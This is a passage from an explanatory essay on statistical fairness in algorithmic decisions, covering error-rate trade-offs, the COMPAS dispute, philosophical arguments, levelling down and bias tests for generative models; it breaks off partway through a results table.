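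Writing down one's understanding of fairness will not persuade anyone who holds a different one. Gallie still expected some benefit when people recognise that a concept is essentially contested, because they then have reason to treat rival uses of it as a permanent source of useful criticism, and their arguments may improve. He also considered the possibility that people who give up hope of winning by argument will try to silence their opponents.

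### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal errors

In the hypothetical group of 1,000 loan applicants, the base rate was 50%, the model's positive predictive value was 70%, and its false negative and false positive rates were both 30%.

Suppose a second group of 1,000 has a base rate of only 20%, and the model has the same predictive value and false negative rate there.

| Second group | Would default | Would repay | Total |
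|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, loan refused | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Not flagged, loan granted | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

People who are flagged are equally likely to default in both groups, and defaulters are equally likely to go unflagged. But the false positive rate in the second group is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. Reliable payers in the first group are four times as likely to be wrongly denied a loan.

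Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these rates. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value and p is the base rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. A share p of the group would default, and the model correctly flags 1 − FNR of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a predictive value of 70% means 30 wrong flags for every 70 correct ones. The wrong flags all fall on people who would have repaid, who make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing the share of the group wrongly flagged by 1 − p gives the false positive rate.

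For the first group, the equation gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7, which is 30%. For the second, it gives 0.2/0.8 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7, which is 7.5%. Only the first term differs. The second group has fewer defaulters, so the model flags fewer people overall and fewer by mistake, and those mistakes are spread over a larger number of reliable payers.

The lender could try to close the gap in several ways. Each pair of figures in the table is for the first and second groups, in that order.

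| What the lender does | Predictive value | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 7.5% |
| Flags more reliable payers in the second group | 70%, 37% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Grants loans at random to three-quarters of flagged people in the first group | 70%, 70% | 82.5%, 30% | 7.5%, 7.5% |
| Uses a much more accurate model | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 2.5% |

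If the lender flagged more people in the second group, it would refuse loans to another 180 people who would have repaid, without benefiting anyone in the first group. If it granted loans at random, the false positive rates would be equal, but it would lend to about 260 more people who would default. Either change would only shift the inequality from one measure to another.

Better prediction reduces the gap in false positive rates from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5. The first group's rate is still four times the second's, because the odds of default are 1 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 4 in the second. If predictive values and false negative rates are equal across the groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates are also equal or the model never flags a reliable payer.

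The lender fails the remaining standard too. It grants loans to 50% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the first group's impact ratio, as New York's auditors would calculate it, is 0.625.

### A theorem about scores

Chouldechova's equation concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. They considered three conditions:

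- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 30%, 30% have the predicted property.
- People who have the property receive the same average score in each group.
- People who lack the property receive the same average score in each group.

They proved that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The two loan groups show why. If scores are calibrated, 30 of every 100 people with a score of 30% will default, so their scores add up to the number of defaulters. The same holds for a whole group, so the scores in the first group, which has 500 defaulters, must add up to 500. If those defaulters have an average score of 70%, their scores add up to 350. The scores of the 500 reliable payers must then add up to the remaining 150, which makes their average score 30%.

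In the second group, the scores must add up to 200. If its 200 defaulters also average 70%, they account for 140, leaving 60 for the 800 reliable payers, an average of 7.5%. Raising the defaulters' average in both groups shrinks the difference, but it disappears only when every defaulter scores 100% and every reliable payer scores zero.

All three conditions can be met when groups have equal base rates. The simplest way is for a lender to give every applicant the same score, equal to the base rate, but the lender would then learn nothing about any of them. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with loan officers doesn't avoid the problem.

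The theorem does not determine which condition to give up. A practical argument for keeping calibration is that if a score of 30% meant a higher risk in one group than in another, a lender would have a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently according to their group. But calibration is not enough for fairness. A lender that gave everyone in the second group a score of 20%, without looking at their records, would be perfectly calibrated for that group. Its most reliable members could reasonably complain that the lender had ignored their individual histories.

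### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these standards concerns COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with criminal records. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and its makers label 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated any higher score as a flag and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

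| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica emphasised the false positives and false negatives. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, White people were much more likely to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the software was fair because flagged defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica's own figures for those rates, 63% and 59%, are broadly in line with Northpointe's claim that they were similar. Castro observes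 in *Just Machines* that both sides were right about the underlying facts.

Because the base rates differed, some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable at any threshold where the predictive values were equal. Critics complained that ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but when the reporters flagged only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged. The equation does not determine the exact size of the imbalance, however. If the predictive values and false negative rates had been equal, the base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants, but the actual ratio at ProPublica's original threshold was 1.9. The base rates also measure arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates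 reflects policing.

ProPublica's data was also faulty. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that it included too many reoffenders, and that correcting this lowered the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error inflated the base rates and distorted the predictive values. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because these are calculated separately for people who did and did not reoffend. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds.

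Chouldechova illustrates the effect of this gap with a hypothetical in which judges add ten months to the sentence of anyone COMPAS flags. On the figures above, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would serve an average of 4.5 extra months, and White defendants in the same position 2.3. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and there the same false positive rates would give more help to Black defendants. The harm depends on how the scores are used, which is one reason Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

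COMPAS also failed Northpointe's preferred standard when ProPublica compared the sexes. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read the score the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Castro notes that software which ignores sex to treat everyone alike can disadvantage women in this way.

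These figures cannot prove that one standard is correct, but they can give people a reason to change their minds. Gallie wrote that in his sport, a brilliant display of fast bowling might convert a wavering supporter of another team, while more committed supporters would admit only that it was impressive. Similarly, someone who cares mainly about predictive values might reconsider after learning that COMPAS had flagged 805 Black defendants who were not arrested again. Somebody else might find the same number troubling and still think that a score should mean the same thing for everyone.

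### The coin argument

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a system can violate most of these standards without being unfair. Hedden asks readers to imagine people who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a system that predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%.

The following numbers illustrate the argument. Two rooms hold 100 people each, and the results are averages.

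| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 90% for 50 people, 10% for the other 50 | 60% for 50 people, 40% for the other 50 |
| People who get heads | 50 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 50, or 90% | 30 of 50, or 60% |

People in Room B suffer four times as many errors of each kind, and a prediction of heads is less trustworthy there. Yet the rule uses the best possible information about each person and ignores which room they are in. The error rates differ only because the coins in Room B are harder to predict. The theorem about base rates doesn't explain the gap, because the base rates are equal. Ignoring some of what is known about the coins in Room A could equalise the error rates, but it would not treat anyone in Room B more fairly.

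If the rule is fair, then fairness does not require equal error rates or equal predictive values. A different mixture of coins would show the same for equal selection rates. The example does not rule out calibration within groups as a requirement, because 60% of the people with a 60% coin get heads whichever room they are in.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They accept Hedden's argument but doubt that it applies to most machine learning. Anyone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender cannot watch one applicant take out a thousand loans, so it has to estimate the applicant's risk from the records of other people who seem similar. They argue that this makes the lender's prediction a morally different type, for which the standards Hedden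 rejects might still be necessary.

If it were always wrong to judge people by the behaviour of others, there would be no point in asking how to do it fairly. Hertweck and colleagues argue that it is sometimes permissible, because other obligations can outweigh the principle of treating people as individuals, for instance when a prediction prevents a greater harm. They add that even permissible predictions of this kind have to be made fairly.

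The reply limits the scope of Hedden's argument, but it doesn't show that any of the standards is necessary for software that learns from many people. Its most useful point is about where the probabilities come from. The people in the rooms know the chances exactly, whereas a lender's model may estimate risk well for a group with many past borrowers and badly for a group with few. Error rates can therefore differ between groups of applicants because the model's estimates are less accurate for one group, which cannot happen with the rooms of coins.

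### Error rates as evidence

A gap in error rates can be a useful warning even if it sometimes has an innocent cause. Hellman, a law professor, defends comparing error rates on roughly these grounds in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman first argues that predictive accuracy is the wrong thing to compare. A score that means the same risk in every group helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge then does.

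This criticism of predictive accuracy goes a little too far. What a judge may fairly do depends partly on what the judge has reason to believe, and a defendant whose score overstates the risk may be jailed as a result. Still, the distinction explains why Northpointe's defence did not satisfy many critics. Accurate beliefs about risk do not settle how much risk justifies detention, or how to balance the interests of people who would have stayed out of trouble against those of possible victims.

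Hellman prefers to compare groups by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A difference in this ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, though it does not in itself make a system unfair. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and missed 532, a ratio of about 3 to 2. For White defendants, it wrongly flagged 349 and missed 461, or about 3 to 4. Its mistakes more often overstated the risk for Black defendants and understated it for White defendants. That pattern calls for an explanation, although it could arise without any fault in the software.

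Two groups can have the same ratio of wrong flags to misses even when their false positive rates differ. In the first loan group the model wrongly flags 150 people and misses 150, and in the second it wrongly flags 60 and misses 60. The ratio is 1 to 1 in both, although reliable payers in the first group are four times as likely to lose a loan by mistake. Someone who looked only at the ratio would have no reason to suspect a problem. Even people who agree to treat errors as evidence therefore have to choose which comparison to make.

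Hellman adds that more accurate software will reduce the unfairness, just as the lender's better model cut the gap in false positive rates by two-thirds. Developers could sometimes improve accuracy by letting a model use race, because the same fact may predict different things in different groups. Hellman argues that US discrimination law, which many developers assume always forbids this, is less of an obstacle than they think.

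Castro is more sceptical of such measures in general. He argues that neither equal false positive rates nor calibration is necessary or sufficient for fairness, because both measure only whether a system applies its rules equally and impartially. Rules can be biased even when everyone applies them impartially. In one of his examples, an education authority hires only from colleges whose graduates have raised pupils' test scores the most. Minority teachers tend to work in poorly funded schools, where scores are slow to rise, so the rule favours colleges with few minority students. Hellman could accept most of this, since a measure can be evidence of unfairness without defining it.

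### The same quarrel among test designers

Psychologists had much the same argument around 1970 about tests for jobs and university places. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had increased pressure on employers to show that their tests were fair, and specialists soon produced competing definitions. In 1968 Cleary proposed that a test is fair if a given score predicts the same performance for every group. This is close to calibration, and Chouldechova notes that testing specialists still widely accept it as a standard.

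Others thought that a test could satisfy Cleary's definition and still exclude too many capable people from a minority. In 1971 Thorndike proposed that each group's share of places should be proportional to the number of its members who would succeed. In 1973 Cole proposed that capable applicants should have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and Linn proposed that the people selected should succeed at the same rate in every group. All three definitions sound reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about the two loan groups.

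| Proposal | First group | Second group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike: acceptances in proportion to people who would succeed | 500 loans for 500 reliable payers | 800 loans for 800 reliable payers | Met |
| Cole: equal chance of acceptance for people who would succeed | 70% of reliable payers get a loan | 92.5% of reliable payers get a loan | Not met |
| Linn: equal success rate among people accepted | 70% of loans repaid | 92.5% of loans repaid | Not met |

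Linn's proposal gives different results depending on which decision one examines. Among people who got loans, repayment rates differed between the two groups, but among people the model flagged, 70% of each group would have defaulted. A lender that wanted to pass could report only the second comparison.

Some of the psychologists concluded that statistics could not settle the question. Darlington wrote in 1971 that any definition of fairness involves a value decision, and in 1976 Hunter and Schmidt described the rival definitions as ethical positions. Jacobs and Wallach reached a similar conclusion about software in 2021.

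The psychologists never agreed on a formula. From the late 1970s they focused on individual test questions, and whether people of equal ability from different groups were equally likely to answer them correctly. Later they also considered how to make tests accessible, such as by giving candidates with disabilities extra time or having someone read the questions aloud. By 2014 the US profession's official standards treated fairness as a concern at every stage, from the design of a test to the use of its scores.

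## What comparisons between groups leave out

If the test designers of the 1970s had agreed on a formula, employers would have known which numbers to compare, but the comparison would still have been incomplete. Similarly, a software auditor with one undisputed metric could overlook much of what people mean by unfair treatment, and developers who adjust a system until its numbers match across groups can leave people worse off.

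### Hiring software and the people it screens

A fairness metric normally describes one system, but some inequalities appear only across many systems. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives automated hiring as an example. Some employers ask applicants to record video interviews that software scores, or to play games that measure how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Employers use these tools mostly for jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them. Even if each tool passed the same share of applicants of every race and sex, the tools would still be used mostly on people applying for low-paid jobs.

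An analyst could in principle widen the comparison by counting how often applicants at different levels of pay face automated screening. But no single employer has the data, and an audit like New York's, which covers race, ethnicity and sex in one tool at a time, gives nobody a reason to collect it.

Equal pass rates also don't show that a tool works. Reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, a product that rates job applicants from video. According to Narayanan, the same recording scored much higher with a bookshelf digitally added to the background or glasses added to the applicant's face. If men and women are equally likely to sit in front of bookshelves, a tool that rewards bookshelves can pass a bias audit. This was a test of one product in 2021, and other tools may do better. But Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance,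 while passing a bias audit has become a selling point.

Employers could reply that ordinary interviews are poor predictors too, and Narayanan agrees. The software might then be cheaper and no worse than the process it replaces. To find out, someone would have to track how well the people hired by each method did the job.

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook on fairness and machine learning, calls writing it "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He describes a movement of civil rights groups, academics and journalists that formed over roughly a decade, and says it focused on group comparisons because they suited so many people. Computer scientists got a well-defined problem, and lawyers could apply existing discrimination law. Newspaper readers grasped a racial gap at once, whereas the lack of a way to appeal a decision rarely provokes the same reaction.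 Companies found equal numbers less threatening than demands for deeper reform. This is a broad sketch by a former insider, and Narayanan admits there are exceptions.

### Reasons, appeals and corrections

Suppose two benefits offices each wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants, whatever their race or sex. One explains every refusal and hears appeals, which reverse four out of five of its mistakes. The other gives no reasons and hears no appeals. An auditor who measures error rates at the first decision will find no difference between the two offices.

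Measuring errors after appeals would help. By then, the northern office wrongly refuses only 1% of eligible claimants, and the auditor could also check whether appeals succeed equally often for each group. But the figures would still leave out some of what the southern office does wrong. When it refuses an ineligible claimant, that counts as a correct decision even if the claimant never learns the reason.

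Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that discrimination law is mainly about procedure, while fairness metrics are mainly about outcomes. For example, an employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law but may not if he fires her for a different reason, although she loses her job either way.

Under the "80% rule" in US employment law, federal agencies treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Some computer scientists have turned this threshold into a definition of fairness, but in a legal dispute it is only the first step. The employer can respond that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then try to show that the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminated less.

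Campaigners have found it harder to win explanations and appeals than to get companies to fix statistical gaps. Narayanan attributes this partly to cost, because appeals need staff, and companies often buy software to spend less on staff. He and a colleague have seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors emerge, point to small print that requires a human to make the final decision.

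### How people are sorted into groups

The result of comparing groups can depend heavily on how people are assigned to them. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) uses age to show this. A lender might find no gap between applicants under 30 and those over 60, even though applicants aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65.

Race and sex are constructs too, although the short lists of boxes on forms make them look simpler. A box is only one way to measure them, and multiracial people may fit several. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) observe in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* that if a form offers only "male" and "female", every later analysis will leave out non-binary people.

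Broad categories can also hide what happens to people who belong to two of them. Suppose a lender's applicants are divided equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and it approves all the Black men and White women but nobody else. It has approved half of each race and half of each sex, so comparing races or sexes separately would show no disparity. Researchers have designed metrics that check every combination of categories, but the groups soon become tiny. Five characteristics with three categories each produce 243 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 applicants would have an average of about four people in each.

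Combining figures can also create a misleading gap between groups. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men to its graduate programmes at a higher rate than women, although more than half of its departments admitted women at a higher rate than men (Foulds and Pan, *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, 2020). Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Foulds and Pan, who defend group comparisons, recommend making them within departments in such a case. Developers who see only the overall gap might try to correct a process that already treated women fairly. Ruggieri and colleagues also warn that a model can be fair on average but unfair in the contexts that matter.

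Another approach is to ask whether the lender would have approved a Black applicant if she had been White and everything else had stayed the same. Ruggieri and colleagues note that the scholars Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu have objected to treating race as something an analyst can change in this way. It is hard to say what "everything else" includes. Because of a history of segregation, race and postcode are closely related in the United States, so the applicant's address, school and savings may all depend partly on her being Black. A comparison that holds them fixed leaves out many of the ways race has affected her life, but if the analyst changes them too, the comparison is with a different person, whose details can't be worked out from the lender's records.

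This objection does not apply to plain comparisons of rates, which describe what happened to people whom a form or an official classified as Black or White. Nor does it rule out a narrower experiment in which a researcher sends employers identical résumés under different names. The names change only what the employers believe about the applicant's race, so a difference in their replies is good evidence of discrimination.

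Counterfactual fairness, a more ambitious method from computer science, lets everything that depends on race change along with it and holds only the rest constant. This avoids the unrealistic comparison, but it requires a model of what race causes, and experts may not agree on one.

### The setting around the software

Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it. This habit, called abstraction, lets them reuse code for many purposes. Selbst and colleagues argue that abstraction misleads people who study fairness, because fairness belongs to institutions such as courts and workplaces, and software is only one part of them. They describe five traps that researchers can fall into this way.

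| Trap | What designers overlook | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people who act on the output | Judges follow a risk score only some of the time |
| Portability | Differences between settings | A fairness method designed for hiring ends up in a court's risk tool |
| Formalism | Aspects of fairness that no formula expresses | A developer treats the 80% rule as the whole of the law |
| Ripple effect | Ways the tool changes people's behaviour | Defendants lie on a questionnaire that affects their scores |
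| Solutionism | The option of building nothing | A court adopts a risk tool when it could simply release people charged with non-violent offences |

The portability trap matters because the same error can do far more harm in one setting than in another. A résumé screen that passes a weak candidate wastes an interview, while a court's tool that wrongly flags a defendant may keep that person in jail. A developer who takes a fairness method from hiring and uses it in the courts also brings along its assumptions about which errors are tolerable.

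A promise of fairness that covers only a tool's recommendations may not hold for the decisions people make with them, a problem known as the framing trap. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70% of Black defendants and 70% of White defendants before trial. Judges follow every recommendation, except that they detain one in seven of the Black defendants whom the tool recommended for release. The courts then release 70% of White defendants and 60% of Black defendants, but an audit of the tool's recommendations would find no disparity.

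Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson, who found that Kentucky's risk assessments benefited White defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient about bail when they started using the scores, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. Examining the scores alone could not have revealed how this disparity arose.

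Stevenson found the Kentucky result by comparing groups, however, so the case is a stronger argument against measuring only the software than against measuring disparities. An analyst can compare who actually goes to jail, who gets the job or who receives treatment. Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can model everything around a system, and suggest including at least one social element, such as the judge's decision. They also advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything.

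### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Developers turn a fairness measure into a target when they maximize a model's accuracy under the constraint that some gap between groups stays small. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to this problem.

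One of their examples is software that selects patients for a preventive treatment with severe side effects. The disease is equally common in two groups, but it more often causes no symptoms in group A, so it is harder to detect there. To add some numbers, suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The software finds 80 of the 100 in group B and 40 of the 100 in group A, and for simplicity it raises no false alarms.

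The gap between 80 and 40 is useful because it shows that doctors need a better test for group A. Suppose a rule requires equal treatment rates. The software must then select another 40 people from the 960 in group A it had passed over, with no evidence about which of them are ill. Only 60 of the 960 have the disease, so a random choice of 40 will include two or three of them. The other 37 or so will suffer the side effects for nothing, and anyone who looks only at the equalized treatment rates will no longer see that the test works badly for group A.

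Some methods for equalising error rates also decide some cases at random when giving each group its own threshold is not enough. The lender in the earlier example did this when it granted loans to a random three-quarters of the people it had flagged in one group. Two people with identical records can then get different decisions, and the lender cannot give a reason to the one it refuses.

Weerts and colleagues think that adjusting for groups is sometimes justified. Suppose managers mark every woman's performance down by about the same amount, and an employer uses software trained on those marks to choose applicants for interview. Lowering the threshold for women by that amount corrects the error. This works because the employer knows the size of the bias and that it affects all women alike, which is rare in practice.

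Foulds and Pan recommend a softer constraint for cases of doubt. They first measure the unadjusted model's accuracy, then reduce the disparity as far as they can while keeping at least, say, 95% of that accuracy. They have sometimes seen accuracy rise slightly. The limit prevents extreme adjustments, but it doesn't protect against a faulty outcome measure. The hospital software from the earlier section could have predicted cost just as accurately and still been wrong about illness.

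### Levelling down

Developers can close a gap between groups by making a system worse for the group it serves better. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this *levelling down*, a term from philosophy. They illustrate it with software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients.

Suppose 1,000 White patients and 1,000 Black patients will develop cancer. The software detects 90% of the cases among White patients and 70% among Black patients. The developers have several options.

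| What the developers do | Detection rate, White patients | Detection rate, Black patients | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the software alone | 90% | 70% | 400 |
| Lower the rate for White patients | 70% | 70% | 600 |
| Meet in the middle | 80% | 80% | 400 |
| Raise only the rate for Black patients | 90% | 80% | 300 |

Lowering the rate for White patients makes the rates exactly equal but helps nobody, and the software fails to predict cancer in 200 more people who have it. Raising only the rate for Black patients misses the fewest cases, but a metric that records only the gap between groups would rank it below both of the equal options.

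Developers can usually raise a detection rate by flagging more doubtful cases, but this also causes more false alarms, so in this example the developers stop at a detection rate of 80%. They could then close the remaining gap only by reclassifying some White patients from high risk to low risk, which does not help Black patients.

Software that maximises accuracy under an equality constraint tends to do this. Changing the predictions it is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to make the rates equal is therefore to move doubtful cases up in the group with the lower rate and down in the group with the higher rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that this strategy is optimal when a model's scores are calibrated.

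They also tested two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on the toolkits' own introductory examples. In each result they present, the two groups' rates became more equal because one rose and the other fell. They acknowledge that this does not prove the losses were avoidable. Stronger evidence comes from a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in detection rates by reducing the average rate for every group.

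Weerts and colleagues identify an exception to the objection that levelling down helps nobody. If an employer can interview only 50 people, rejecting someone from one group opens a place for someone from another. The same could be true of a clinic with a fixed number of scans, where fewer scans for White patients would allow more for Black patients. The objection is strongest when one person's correct diagnosis takes nothing from anyone else.

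Some philosophers think equality is good in itself, and could say that equal detection at 70% is better in one respect. Mittelstadt and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a government makes access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing. Few egalitarians would support that policy, even if they saw some value in the equality, because most of them also care how well people live.

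Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal rates. A regulator might require cancer software to detect at least 85% of cases in every group, which would give developers no reason to make it worse for anyone. A minimum can become a bad target too, since software that flags every patient detects 100% of cases. Regulators would also have to limit false alarms, and somebody would have to decide how many unnecessary scans are acceptable for each extra cancer found.

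### What group comparisons have achieved

From the late 1970s, St George's, a medical school in London, used a computer program for the first selection of applicants. Its developers adjusted the program until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's. Foulds and Pan recount that the developers deliberately built it to give women and racial minorities less chance of an interview, because the panel did the same. The program was accurate by the usual test. A rejected applicant could not have proved discrimination from one letter, but comparing interview rates between groups would have revealed it.

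Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016 is a similar case. Residents could see only whether their own address qualified. A Bloomberg investigation found that White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to have access to the service. Amazon said it had based its choices on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but thinks democratic politics should settle how far the company must go to correct it, because some fairness metric will support almost any answer.

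Such comparisons can also force an institution to explain itself. Foulds and Pan (2020) describe how a large enough disparity in hiring shifts the burden of proof under US law to the employer, which must then justify its methods. This helps applicants, who rarely have access to an employer's records.

Foulds and Pan make a similar argument for acting when nobody knows whether a disparity is unjust. Removing a legitimate disparity by mistake harms the better-off group, which can usually bear it more easily, whereas leaving an unjust one harms people who are already disadvantaged. Intervening is therefore better if the two mistakes are equally likely. This is plausible when the intervention moves jobs or places from one group to another, but the argument fails when the intervention harms the better-off group without helping the disadvantaged one.

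Despite his criticism, Narayanan credits the movement with several repairs. Facebook introduced a system to reduce disparities in who sees certain advertisements, though he refers readers to a later outside evaluation of it. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening résumés after finding it was biased against women. Police in the United Kingdom changed a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He believes that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. He also acknowledges that it is hard to test the common fear that small repairs delay deeper reform.

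He concludes that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics, which can alert people to discrimination, and "should never be treated as constraints to be satisfied". Mittelstadt and colleagues also value the metrics as warnings and object to using them to choose which model to deploy. "Never" is probably too strong. Foulds and Pan found that career-advice software trained on social media data recommended computing and management more often to boys, and nursing, customer service and homemaking more often to girls. Adding a parity constraint made the recommendations less stereotyped. Suggesting computing to more girls takes no job away from a boy, and there was no correct recommendation for the constraint to change. Cancer screening is different because a patient either will or won't develop the disease, and a patient can die if a constraint changes a correct prediction.

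## Measuring fairness in models that write text and make images

Software that recommends careers or detects cancer has a limited set of outputs, so an analyst can count how often each group gets each one. A generative model writes text or makes images in response to a request, called a *prompt*, and has no fixed set of outputs to count. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a nurse, there is no correct story to compare the result with, and the same prompt may produce a different story next time.

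*Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) points out that people use one model for many purposes, and that the same fault can matter much more in some than in others. A chatbot that produces offensive text 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not in a mental health service.

It is also often unclear who gains or loses. A lender's model gives or refuses a loan to a particular applicant, but when a chatbot writes a story that portrays Muslim men as fanatics, nobody has applied for anything, and the people it demeans may never read it. Researchers call demeaning a group in this way a *representational harm*, and the loss of a loan or a job an *allocative harm*.

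Images raise the same problem. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for 16 pictures each of chief executives, lawyers, computer scientists and nurses. More than 85% of the pictures for the high-status jobs showed men who appeared to be white. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the pictures should match the present workforce, match the whole population, or show every group equally often. Developers who push their models towards diversity can also go wrong. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 both produced historically implausible pictures, such as racially diverse Vikings.

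### Four common tests

Researchers mostly use four kinds of test, often in combination.

| Test | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Send two prompts that differ only in a name or group, and compare the outputs | A name can suggest class or age as well as race or sex |
| Word counts | Count words from a list of stereotypes in the outputs about each group | The list misses stereotypes in other words and catches innocent uses |
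| Scoring by another model | Have a second model rate each output, for instance for how positive it is | The second model may be biased |
| Refusal rates | Compare how often the model declines requests from or about each group | Whether a refusal does harm depends on the request |

A model used to rate another model's outputs can have a large bias of its own. Truong and colleagues cite research in which detectors of toxic language flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. If a detector like that rates a chatbot's outputs, some of the measured disparity will come from the detector.

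Some tests also have little connection to any harm. One published test item was about an exchange student's liking for Norwegian salmon and choice of extracurricular activities, and a wrong answer to it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) checked whether short, artificial tests of bias predict how models behave in realistic tasks. The researchers ran three short tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation on seven models, then measured the same kind of bias in bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for English learners that the models wrote. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was also the least biased in the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance. Seven models is a small sample, but the short tests would not have helped a buyer choose among them.

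### Four results from one model

Vladimirova and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of prompt. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download. Each prompt described a person as a man or a woman, as Christian or Muslim, and as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. It then asked for one of four kinds of text: a profile of a job applicant, a story, an account of an incident at work, or a personnel memo assessing the person for a job. They wrote five wordings for each kind, which made 320 prompts.

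They ran every prompt five times under each of two settings, one of which made the model's choice of words more random. Each of the five runs used a different *seed*, the number that starts the random process. They searched the resulting 3,200 texts for twelve words associated with stereotypes, including "submissive", "oppressed" and "fanatical".

In their example, an auditor flags a group if more than 5% of the texts about it contain one of the words. Each percentage below is based on 200 texts.

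| Kind of text | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Flagged groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | Christian men |
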